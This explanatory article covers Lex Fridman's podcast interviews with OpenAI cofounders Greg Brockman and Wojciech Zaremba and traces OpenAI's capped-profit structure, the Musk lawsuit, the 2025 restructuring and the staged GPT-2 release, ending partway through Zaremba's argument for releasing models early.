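# Lex Fridman's interviews with OpenAI cofounders Greg Brockman (2019) and Wojciech Zaremba (2021)

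## What are the two interviews, and what was OpenAI when they were recorded?

Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba are cofounders of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. Lex Fridman interviewed each of them on his podcast before ChatGPT existed. Brockman's interview, episode 17, came out on 3 April 2019 and runs for 85 minutes. Zaremba's, episode 215, came out on 29 August 2021 and runs for almost three hours. Both interviews are about OpenAI's attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people can do, and to make sure everyone benefits from it.

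Fridman is an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had worked on self-driving cars. He started the podcast in 2018 as a series about AI. By 2021 he had dropped "AI" from its name, and guests could expect questions about aliens and death.

Anyone quoting the interviews should take care. Speech-recognition software produced the full transcripts, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Greg Brockman* and *Wojciech Zaremba*, and transcribed "Isaac Asimov" as "Asa Geismov". These transcripts don't name the speakers, so readers have to infer from context who is talking. A condensed transcript on the site CEOInterviews.AI, *Wojciech Zaremba* (2026), names the speakers but gets some wrong, and attributes one of Zaremba's main answers about AI progress to Fridman.

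### The two speakers, then and now

Brockman grew up in North Dakota and expected to become a mathematician. Around the end of high school he drafted a chemistry textbook. A friend told him he would never publish it without a PhD, so he built a website for his ideas instead, which was how he found programming. He told Fridman that programming appealed to him because it lets one person with an idea affect the whole planet, which is much harder for someone who has to move physical things.

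Brockman dropped out of college in 2010 to join the payments company Stripe and became its chief technology officer, according to *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026). He left in 2015 to help found OpenAI, where he was chief technology officer when Fridman interviewed him. He is now its president, according to a company announcement of 13 August (OpenAI, 2026). In July he took charge of the ChatGPT product business after the executive Fidji Simo left (PYMNTS, *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo's Departure*, 2026). A month later, Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) described him as bringing more of the company's operations under his control while it prepared to go public.

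Zaremba had led OpenAI's robotics work, including a project on a robot hand, before he moved to language. In August 2021 he was running the teams behind GPT-3, which generated text, and Codex, which wrote computer code. He called Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a close friend, one of the most prolific AI scientists in the world, and said that his own "super skill" was getting people to collaborate. Sutskever did not manage anyone, but Zaremba liked managing and had trained several of OpenAI's research managers.

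Zaremba later started the team that shapes the personality of OpenAI's models and an effort that led to its reasoning models, as the journalist Alex Heath reported in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (2026). In March 2026 he left that research to become head of AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation, the organisation's nonprofit side. Fortune (2026) called him one of a handful of cofounders still at OpenAI. The Foundation has since published *Resilience in the age of AI*, his account of the programme to prepare society for more capable AI.

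### How hard Fridman pressed, and how the conversations differ

Fridman is a friendly interviewer, and with Brockman he was almost an ally. He called OpenAI's mission "a beacon of hope" for researchers. A few weeks earlier OpenAI had created OpenAI LP, a company through which it could take investors' money, and this was the obvious thing to be sceptical about. Fridman did ask how OpenAI would keep profit from interfering with the mission, but then said he did not see why profit should interfere with doing good at all, and suggested that Google and Facebook might manage both. Brockman raised the objection himself, citing logging companies in the rainforest as an example of what happens when society sets the guardrails badly.

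Some of Fridman's questions were sharper. He asked why a company like OpenAI would not keep the power of an AGI to itself. Brockman answered, "The charter," meaning the 2018 document in which OpenAI set out its mission and principles. Fridman then asked what a charter does from day to day. Brockman talked about the nonprofit's board and about employees, who he said spoke up all the time when something looked wrong. Fridman did not ask for an example, which would be more useful today than the general assurance.

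Fridman challenged Zaremba most on therapy. Zaremba thought it should be possible to build a superhuman AI therapist, since a machine could read far more transcripts than any person and talk to many patients at once. Fridman found the idea terrifying where suicide was at stake, and said the problem was much harder than people imagine. Zaremba conceded that current models were nowhere near good enough, and said he would not start with high-stakes cases or without humans working alongside the AI.

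The larger difference lies in whom each guest speaks for. Brockman says "we" nearly throughout, and his answers keep returning to the Charter, the board and the policy team. The interview is good evidence of OpenAI's official position in spring 2019. Zaremba mostly speaks for himself, and much of what he talks about is consciousness, meditation and love. He explains all of these with ideas from his work:

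- Consciousness might have to do with compression. A system that predicts the world well has in effect compressed it, and at some point it may pay the compressor to compress itself. He offered this as a guess.
- Love means helping another person to maximise their reward function. The phrase comes from reinforcement learning, which is training a system by trial and error with a numerical reward.
- The ego resembles the text that a user puts in front of GPT to tell it who it is supposed to be. In deep meditation, he said, a person can experience things without that prompt.

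According to the timings in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Wojciech Zaremba* (2021), the chapter marked "AI safety" lasts just under seven minutes, while psychedelics and meditation get more than eleven. Some of Zaremba's other remarks also bear on safety, such as his caution about therapists, so the chapter title slightly understates how much he discusses it. But the interview doesn't offer a worked-out policy.

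On questions of power, Zaremba repeatedly deferred to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. When Fridman asked whether holding something like an AGI might corrupt him, Zaremba said that control should eventually pass to more people, and then that he would rather rely on Altman for the details. He called himself a "naive hippie" and described his confidence in Altman as "insane trust". Brockman, asked about much the same worry two years earlier, had pointed to a document and a board. The two reassurances are quite different, but Zaremba was describing what he personally relied on, so it would be unfair to read his answer as a change in OpenAI's position.

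### From a dinner in 2015 to ChatGPT

Brockman told the Lex Fridman Podcast that OpenAI's founders spent a whole evening over dinner in July 2015 discussing whether it was too late to start a lab with first-rate people. AI had moved from universities into industry, and the big technology companies employed many of the best researchers. The founders knew they could never match those companies' resources, and they needed five to ten good people at once, while an ordinary startup can begin with two. They concluded that starting the lab "wasn't obviously impossible". Brockman said OpenAI developed in the opposite order from an ordinary startup, which builds a product, finds users, raises money, and only later attracts the attention of giant competitors.

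The main dates up to ChatGPT are these:

- **December 2015:** The founders announce OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory.
- **April 2018:** OpenAI publishes the Charter.
- **June 2018:** It releases the first GPT, a language model, meaning a neural network that has learned to predict the next word of a text.
- **August 2018:** Its bots for the video game Dota 2, which learned by reinforcement learning, lose two games to professional teams. They beat the world champions the following April, ten days after Brockman's episode came out.
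- **February 2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2 but holds back the largest version's model weights. These are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run and alter it.
- **March 2019:** It creates OpenAI LP.
- **June 2020:** It begins to offer outside developers access to GPT-3 through its own servers.
- **June to August 2021:** GitHub previews Copilot, a programming assistant that runs on Codex, and OpenAI opens Codex itself to selected developers.
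- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

When Brockman was interviewed in 2019, OpenAI was a laboratory of around a hundred people with nothing on sale. By Zaremba's interview in 2021, it had paying customers for its language models, though hardly anyone outside the technology world used them. By August 2026 the company counted more than a billion weekly users.

Zaremba explained that predicting the next word matters because a great many tasks become text completion when laid out the right way. To get a translation, a user can format the text like a page from a language-teaching website, with an English sentence after the label "EN" and an empty space after the label "FR". The most likely continuation is the sentence in French. Similarly, the most likely text after a question is an answer. He also said that GPT-3 could write a few coherent paragraphs before it lost coherence, partly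 because it had learned from human writing and never from its own mistakes.

### Brockman's case for the mission

Brockman gave Fridman a fairly complete argument for why OpenAI should exist, though he scattered it over the first half hour. It starts from the premise that inventors all build on the same earlier work, so nobody can hope to make something that no one else ever would. Two people came up with the telephone on the same day. Without Einstein, someone else would have found relativity, perhaps twenty years later. The chip industry kept pace with Moore's law for half a century, whichever company led. Brockman thought that inventors can shift the date of an invention a little, but that their only other real freedom is to "set the initial conditions under which a technology is born".

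His example was the internet. It won out over competing networks, and it came from people with an academic outlook who wanted anyone to be able to connect. He believed this had shaped the next forty years, though he said things might now be shifting.

The internet is only one example, which is thin support for such a general claim. It is also a slightly awkward example for OpenAI, because the internet's founders worked largely on public money and OpenAI had just turned to investors. Fridman did not question Brockman's treatment of timing. Brockman considers a change in timing the small thing an inventor can do, but his own figure for relativity is twenty years. If making AGI safe is a hard research problem, twenty extra years could matter more than who builds it, and a new lab that joins in may shorten that time.

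The argument also depends on AGI being close enough to worry about. On this point, Brockman reviewed the history of neural networks, computing systems loosely modelled on the brain. Newspapers promised that the perceptron, an early neural network from the late 1950s, would lead to machines that could recognise people and translate speech, but it could do neither. Critics spent a decade discrediting the approach, and funding disappeared. Interest returned in the 1980s, which Brockman attributed more to bigger computers than to new algorithms, but the networks of the time had about twenty neurons and could learn very little. The approach didn't start to beat everything else until 2012. By then, two collapses in funding and interest had made AGI almost a taboo subject among researchers, and he thought they had drawn the wrong lesson.

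Three properties of deep learning, the modern form of the technique, persuaded him that this time was different:

- **Generality.** A handful of tools handles speech recognition, translation, game playing and much else.
- **Competence.** The results beat the specialised methods. In computer vision a deep network could replace forty years of earlier work and do better.
- **Scalability.** A larger network with more data and computing power works better, again and again.

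Brockman did not claim that scaling alone would produce AGI. "There are clearly missing pieces," he said, naming reasoning as one. But he expected AGI within his lifetime, and possibly much sooner than most people thought. Zaremba similarly told Fridman in 2021 that progress comes from computing power, algorithms and data, which multiply one another, and that OpenAI's internal studies had found larger gains from computing power than from algorithms. Unlike Brockman, he added that spending cannot keep growing exponentially, because nobody can invest ten trillion dollars.

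Brockman also raised the question of why OpenAI was trying to build AGI when it said AGI was risky. He replied that people underrate the benefits because they are hard to picture. Someone in 1950 who wanted to predict Uber would first have had to predict the internet, satellite positioning and a phone in every pocket. A bad outcome is easier to argue for, since it takes only one thing going wrong. He wanted an AGI to read the whole scientific literature and look for cures, and to help create material abundance. These benefits are a reason to want AGI, but they don't show that the risks are small enough to accept.

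When Fridman asked how hard it would be to keep AI development on a good track, Brockman described OpenAI's three arms. Capabilities did the technical work of making systems more powerful. Safety worked on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people want or value. Policy dealt with governance and whose values AI systems should pursue. Brockman did not estimate the difficulty, but he said early results on teaching machines human preferences were encouraging.

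He thought people neglected the policy arm. If the safety team succeeded completely and a very powerful system did whatever its operator wanted, the most important questions would be "who's the operator, what do they want", and what happens to everybody else. The United States, China, Russia and other countries have different ideas of how a society should run, and he said nobody had a ready answer for how they would live together once such systems existed.

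## Why did OpenAI take investors, and did the safeguards Brockman described last?

OpenAI took investors because its founders concluded that donations would never pay for AGI. Brockman told Fridman that OpenAI's new structure would keep those investors from steering it away from its mission. Seven years later, the nonprofit still controls the company, but investors' returns are no longer capped. OpenAI's newest statement of principles also leaves out its earlier promise to help a rival that gets close to AGI first.

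Brockman said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that OpenAI spent its first year getting started, then realised in about 2017 that AGI would take "many billions of dollars", far more than a nonprofit could raise. The founders looked at every legal structure they could find, but none quite fitted. They also needed to agree on what a new structure should protect, so they spent about a year compiling the Charter, with a good deal of argument from employees.

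OpenAI says in its Charter that it expects to need substantial resources and promises to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise the mission. Brockman saw a tension between two of the Charter's aims. OpenAI wanted to build AGI itself, which takes a startup's will to beat everyone else, but it also said it would be content if somebody else built AGI and shared the benefits. He tried never to describe OpenAI's goal as simply building AGI, because the goal was for AGI to go well.

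### What the founders' notes from 2017 show

Brockman's explanation to Fridman left out a fight over who would control the new company. Elon Musk, a cofounder and early donor, left the board in February 2018 after losing that fight. He sued in August 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had exploited his altruism to get him to fund the venture (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). The case made private notes and emails public.

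Musk had doubts about the nonprofit form from the start. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, he wrote that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. According to notes of a September 2017 call, he was looking for a way to turn OpenAI into a "B-corp or C-corp or something" that was still essentially philanthropic. (A C-corp is an ordinary company. The founders used "B-corp" for one with a social purpose.) OpenAI chose which extracts from these notes to publish in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a reply to the lawsuit. OpenAI says there that Musk demanded majority equity and full control, and that the others refused. OpenAI (2025) also told the court that they had refused to give him control, and Fortune (2025) similarly describes a fight over control and how to pay for larger models.

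After breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote in his notes of 6 November 2017, "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp". He added that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Two months earlier, Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, had emailed Musk that Brockman would like to continue with the nonprofit structure, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

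OpenAI says Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit on his terms, which included two more board seats for him and a promise not to quit for some time. By its account, they thought it would be deceptive to accept and then convert the nonprofit without him, so they never accepted, and nobody lied. The "lie" note fits this explanation quite well, since it reads as a reason not to make a promise. A line in the same entry fits less well, because in it Brockman predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". The legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported that when Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial in January 2026, she ruled that the notes allowed several interpretations, one of which would support Musk's claim of fraud.

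The notes support what Brockman told Fridman about money. The founders told Musk that they would eventually need $10 billion, a forecast of what AGI would cost, and he replied that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the figure. But Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million in 2018, and noted that more money would not make it move faster at that point.

In May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026), so the trial did not settle whether the founders had broken a promise. Musk had asked the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).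 He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court (The Decoder, 2026).

### How OpenAI LP limited its investors

With Musk gone, the founders created OpenAI LP. In the announcement of 11 March 2019, which Brockman and Sutskever wrote, OpenAI (2019) set out these limits:

- The nonprofit's board controlled the company.
- Only a minority of the board's members could hold a financial stake in the company at one time.
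- Only members without a stake could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, which included every decision about payouts.
- Investors and employees signed papers, headed by a big purple box, accepting that the Charter came first even if it cost them their whole stake.
- First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected lower multiples in later rounds.

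An investor who put $10 million into the first round could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would be worth $5 billion without the cap, the investor gets $1 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $4 billion. If the stake would be worth $200 million, the cap has no effect, and the investor gets twenty times the original investment.

So the cap had no effect on a company that was merely very successful. Brockman told Fridman that it was meant for the case where OpenAI builds AGI and creates an astronomical amount of value. The capped returns would then be a small fraction of the total, and investors and employees would do about as well as at "a pretty successful startup". The cap settles who gets the money after AGI, but it does much less to limit the pressure for profit before then, because investors keep every dollar until they reach the cap. The rules about the board were supposed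 to limit that pressure.

Those rules depended on somebody recognising a conflict of interest. Three of the eight board members (Brockman, Sutskever and Altman) worked for the company, and a fourth, Reid Hoffman, had a charitable foundation that had invested in it. OpenAI also said in the announcement that it would focus only on new technology, not commercial products, and that it hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI. It began selling access to GPT-3 fifteen months later.

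### Brockman's comparison of a company with an AGI

Brockman defended having a for-profit company by asking Fridman to think of the most impactful nonprofits and then the most impactful for-profits, because the second list is much easier to write. He thought nonprofits are pure but too little happens in them, while too much happens in for-profits. He saw a company as more powerful than any human and in some ways running itself, so getting good results from one is "very similar" to getting good results from an AGI. In both cases, he thought, somebody has to set the guardrails, and the benefits are massive if they do it well.

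Brockman's main safeguard was a change in fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in someone else's interest. An ordinary company owes this duty to its shareholders, which he said rules out certain decisions. OpenAI LP owed it to the Charter, so it could always do what was right by the Charter, even at the expense of its own stakeholders.

The comparison works against Brockman in one respect, because much of the worry about AGI is that a capable system might remove the limits people put on it. The people running OpenAI could likewise rewrite the limits on the company. They had reserved the right to do so, writing in the announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

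Irpan's blog post *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, drafted the day after the announcement, set out critics' questions. If a nonprofit could become a capped-profit company, what would stop it from moving further toward profit? Could the hundredfold cap be raised to a thousandfold? Could board members with financial stakes use their wealth to take control of OpenAI's decisions?

Irpan himself was fairly relaxed. He thought that anyone who expected AGI soon would have to raise money in a similar way, and that what critics really doubted was whether OpenAI believed its own argument. But the objection about restructuring applies even if the founders are sincere, because founders who believe they need ever more money also have a reason to loosen the terms.

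### Who would hold the power of an AGI?

OpenAI promises in the Charter to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Besides that document and the board, Brockman relied on employees, who hold the "keys to the technical kingdom". He wanted to hire people willing to do what was worse for them but better for the Charter.

Zaremba deferred to Altman on how to spread control of AGI more widely. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described a blog post in which Altman proposed taxing companies' equity rather than their profits and distributing the proceeds. He also trusted Altman because Altman had already spent a lot of money on a project to test a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

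A tax on equity can raise money from a valuable company that reports no profit, which matters for AI companies that spend more than they earn. But Fridman had asked about power, and the tax would spread only wealth. People could receive a payment from an AGI company every year and have no say in what it does. The plan also needs a government to adopt it, so OpenAI can't use it as a check on itself.

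In November 2023 the nonprofit's board, which Brockman had relied on, dismissed Altman, whom Zaremba had relied on. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned in protest. Brockman had spoken of the board and the employees as two supports for the same mission, but most of the staff opposed the board and threatened to leave. Within days Altman and Brockman were back.

Fortune (2025) reported that the episode made many investors realise the board's duty could conflict with their returns, and that they insisted to Altman that the board must not jeopardise their investment again. OpenAI had warned investors in the purple box in 2019 that the mission could cost them their money. Whether or not the board was right about Altman, it had the legal power that Brockman described but could not make its decision last.

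### What replaced the cap

The cap on investors' returns had already changed by then. Altman said in 2021 that it was down to single digits, meaning less than ten times their investment, in line with the 2019 announcement. In 2023 the press reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, but OpenAI did not confirm this. At that rate, a hundredfold cap would become a thousandfold one in about thirteen years. According to the Daily Journal, Musk claimed in court that Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 had already removed the caps.

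OpenAI openly abandoned its cap on investors' returns on 28 October 2025, when it reorganised its ownership. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the result. The company is now OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, and all its shareholders own ordinary stock with no limit on returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any AGI that an independent panel has verified (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*).

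The investor in the earlier example would now keep the whole $5 billion. What the nonprofit gains or loses depends on how well the company does. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the old caps had limited investors and employees to $300 billion in total:

| Total value to share out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | nothing | $78 billion |
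| $1 trillion | $700 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit does better under the new terms if OpenAI is moderately successful, and far worse if it succeeds on the scale Brockman said the original structure was designed for. A warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later, makes up some of the difference if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

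The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit lost an enormous amount, and quotes Brockman's prediction that success would create "orders of magnitude more value than any existing company". He notes that OpenAI has not published the formula for the warrant, and doubts that the company will honour it.

OpenAI's chairman, by contrast, argues that the Foundation now has a route to major resources before AGI arrives, and that it will begin with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society from AI's risks (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). This is an advantage, since under the caps the nonprofit might have waited decades for its share or never received one. By December 2026 the Foundation had $167 billion and was the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report carried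 in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Still, anyone who shared OpenAI's expectations of AGI should have preferred the nonprofit's old terms.

Nonprofit control has lasted better than the cap, at least formally. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. But the directors largely supervise themselves, because the two boards have nearly the same members. At first, the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was the only one of the Foundation's eight directors who wasn't on the company's board, and a second was due to leave it within a year.

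OpenAI describes every Foundation director except Altman as independent, but Gioino (2026) reported concern about board members who are investors and share directly in the profits. OpenAI's description of the new structure does not mention the 2019 rule that barred board members with financial stakes from voting on payouts.

The company's duty has changed too. Brockman had said that the Charter would always take precedence. A public benefit corporation must advance its stated mission and consider the interests of all its stakeholders, which leaves more room to weigh the mission against those interests. OpenAI did promise, before the change, that the mission would always guide safety decisions. Its stakeholders may soon include ordinary shareholders. OpenAI, now valued at $852 billion, has filed confidential papers that would let it go public, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork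 for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026).

### The promise to help a rival

Brockman's other safeguard dealt with competition between laboratories. He gave the example of self-driving car makers, who face "huge amounts of pressure to get rid of safety" because they are racing each other. He feared that several teams would each see a way to AGI, decide that they would lose if they took the slower, safer route, and take the fast one.

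Under the assist commitment in its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first. The details are left to each case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. In 2019 OpenAI said it would merge with such an organisation even if its investors got nothing. Brockman told Fridman, "we're not going to try to leapfrog". He added that the promise could not be unilateral, and that other serious developers needed to make similar ones.

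The promise is hard to rely on, because OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is. Laboratories have reasons to hide their best results, so a rival's chance of success may pass 50% without OpenAI knowing. The Charter also says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge" of AI capabilities to have any influence. So until the promise's condition is met, OpenAI has to take part in the race that Brockman was worried about.

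OpenAI has not publicly withdrawn the commitment, and the Charter on its website still contained it in June 2026. But the five principles that Altman (2026) published that April in *Our principles* do not mention it. He keeps the concern about concentrated power, and comes close to Zaremba's view when he writes that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions alone. He says only one thing about rivals, which is that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

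Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer project. This goes slightly further than Altman did, since he repealed nothing and did not mention the Charter. But OpenAI's (2026) public policy agenda, published in June, named the five new principles as the guide to its work, so it is doubtful that the company still considers itself bound by the old promise. Altman also committed to being transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not explain why the promise to step aside was missing.

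## Why did OpenAI hold back GPT-2, and how had its view of release changed by 2021?

OpenAI held back GPT-2 in February 2019 partly because people might use it to write fake news and spam. Brockman told Fridman that holding it back was also practice for later models, which would be more dangerous. By 2021 Zaremba was arguing that a company should let outsiders use each new model early. Both men believed that nobody fully knows what a new language model can do, even after training it. They drew opposite conclusions partly because OpenAI couldn't take GPT-2 back after publishing it, whereas it ran GPT-3 on its own servers and could cut off access.

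### What OpenAI released, and when

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in the text of eight million web pages. It chose the pages from Reddit links that had earned at least three points from other users. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, more than ten times as many as the first GPT. Given an opening line, GPT-2 could continue for a page or more. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half its samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit or The Lord of the Rings, but it sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water.

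OpenAI published the model in four sizes:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; selected partners also got the two larger models |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a standard agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

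When Brockman's interview came out in April, the public had only the smallest version of GPT-2, about a twelfth of the full size, and OpenAI had not yet promised to release any others. In February it had said only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months and that it was not sure it had made the right decision. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, and MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's stance.

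### Brockman's argument for practising early

Brockman was mostly worried about where language models were heading. GPT-2 was a bigger version of a model OpenAI had published the previous June, which he called "a good academic toy". The extra size had produced coherent prose, which OpenAI hadn't seen before. OpenAI was going to make GPT-2 ten, a hundred and a thousand times bigger, and he told Lex Fridman, "we don't know what we're gonna get". He was confident that OpenAI would not want to release some later model "into the wild", so it would have to start holding models back at some point between the academic toy and that one.

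He said the decision on GPT-2 itself could have gone either way, and that OpenAI could perhaps have waited until GPT-3 to hold a model back. He was glad it hadn't waited, because AI researchers had no custom of withholding work for safety reasons, and such customs take years to develop. His example was responsible disclosure in computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a company's software tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, and goes public if it does nothing. Before the security community settled on this, a company might ignore the person who reported a flaw, or try to prosecute them.

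The analogy works well for how slowly norms develop, but less well for what the delay achieves. A software company uses the time to write a fix, under pressure from a deadline. Nobody could fix GPT-2's ability to produce fake news, so other people could at best prepare for it by building detectors or becoming more sceptical. OpenAI had also set itself no deadline.

Brockman also cited the public reaction in defense of the decision. Some people said OpenAI should obviously have released the model, and others said it obviously should not have, which he said "almost definitionally means that holding it back was the correct decision". But disagreement shows at most that the answer is uncertain. If disagreement were enough to justify withholding a model, a few determined objectors could keep any model unpublished forever.

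A better argument for caution is that OpenAI can end a delay at any time but can't undo publication. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a model has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Publishing immediately would do 1 unit of net harm on average. If nine months of study would reveal which case is true, and the delay would reduce the good from 10 units to 9, then waiting would do 8.1 units of good on average, because OpenAI would publish only if the model turned out to be harmless. The argument holds only if OpenAI learns something during the delay and nobody else publishes a copy first.

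### The critics, and the copy from Brown University

Many academic language researchers disliked the decision. A day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) listed their complaints, including that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking media hype. The digital-rights group EFF pointed out that OpenAI had given a few journalists access to the full model before publishing the research, and that headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. Sam Bowman of New York University told Axios (*Keeping AI away from the bad guys*) that the decision felt like a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed down researchers without making anyone safer in the long run. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, people who worked on AI policy were much more positive and appreciated the attempt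 to start a norm, even if this model was not especially risky.

The Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang made a fuller case against withholding in The Gradient's *OpenAI*. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, so governments have to restrict access. But a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know about it. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew they could be altered. Everyone has heard of Photoshop, so it has done little damage. Zhang therefore thought OpenAI should publicise what GPT-2 could do by letting people use it. He also thought the model was too weak to be dangerous. In OpenAI's showcase story about unicorns, the animals have a single horn in one sentence and four in the next.

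An opposing essay, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, replied that fake media had never been so easy to generate, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The Photoshop comparison is weak here because a person has to spend time on each faked photograph, while a language model can write thousands of fake comments for very little money. General scepticism also does harm, since people who distrust everything they read will distrust true reports too. Zhang did accept that a short delay might be sensible for some deceptive technologies, as long as OpenAI committed to a release date. Such a commitment would have brought OpenAI's policy closer to the security practice Brockman admired.

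The delay also depended on nobody else publishing an equivalent model, and nobody did for about six months. In August 2019 two master's students at Brown University, who had never worked on language models, trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter version and published it. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. The students started from the code for Grover, a similar model from another laboratory, and collected their own set of web pages. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard tests.

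The students argued that if they could do this, many other people could too, and that researchers needed large models to detect the output of large models. People were still downloading the students' dataset almost 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes* (2023).

But the new norm Brockman hoped for did spread, at least for a few months. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published the full-sized model. The start-up Hugging Face and the laboratory behind Grover had both explicitly copied OpenAI's approach and held back their larger models. This kind of norm needs nearly everyone to follow it, though, because one public copy is enough to make the others' restraint pointless.

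### What OpenAI learned in nine months

OpenAI used the time to study misuse, partly through outside researchers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, its 2019 report on the episode, explains that the gaps between releases let OpenAI weigh risks and benefits as the models got larger.

Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's articles. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the result doesn't show how convincing the unselected output was. In a later comparison, people rated the credibility of the 355-million-parameter version's text at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version's at 6.72 and the full model's at 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model.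 The larger increase had come with the 774-million version, which OpenAI had already released in August.

A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on texts from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and found that the model could produce synthetic propaganda for each. OpenAI found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is mildly reassuring at best, because OpenAI admitted that it could not know about every threat, and until November it was mostly observing use of the smaller models.

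OpenAI's detection program identified about 95% of the full model's text, which isn't enough in practice. Suppose a website receives a million posts and a model wrote 1% of them. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both human and model posts would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes. It would also wrongly flag 49,500 human posts, so more than four out of five flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI thought a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and it expected detection to get harder as models grew.

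### Brockman on bots and deception

Brockman had expected this. When Fridman asked whether people would always be able to identify bots online, Brockman called it "a losing battle". CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites ask visitors to read, had worked only while computers were bad at reading them, and he found some hard himself. OpenAI's later experience supports his view. In January 2023 it released a public tool for detecting AI-written text, but withdrew it six months later because it was too inaccurate.

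He suggested checking where content comes from instead of examining the content itself. For example, a website could tie an account to a real identity. He recognised that this would threaten privacy and anonymity. He said good "reputation networks" might be one solution but didn't explain how they would work.

He also thought it might matter less in future whether someone online was a human or a machine, since a joke is still funny if an AI wrote it. But he objected to AI that pretends to be human, and he wanted "hard lines" against deception. This is somewhat at odds with his forecast, because a rule against secret bots is hard to enforce if nobody can identify them. The rule could still restrain companies that want to obey the law, but it would do much less to stop the propagandists and spammers OpenAI was worried about.

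### Zaremba's case for releasing early

Zaremba told Lex Fridman in 2021 that OpenAI could see some of a model's capabilities but did not "fully understand everything that the model can do". He thought one of the best ways to find out was to let other people probe it. GPT-3 had already surprised its makers by writing simple code, such as a function to add two numbers, and this led them to build Codex.

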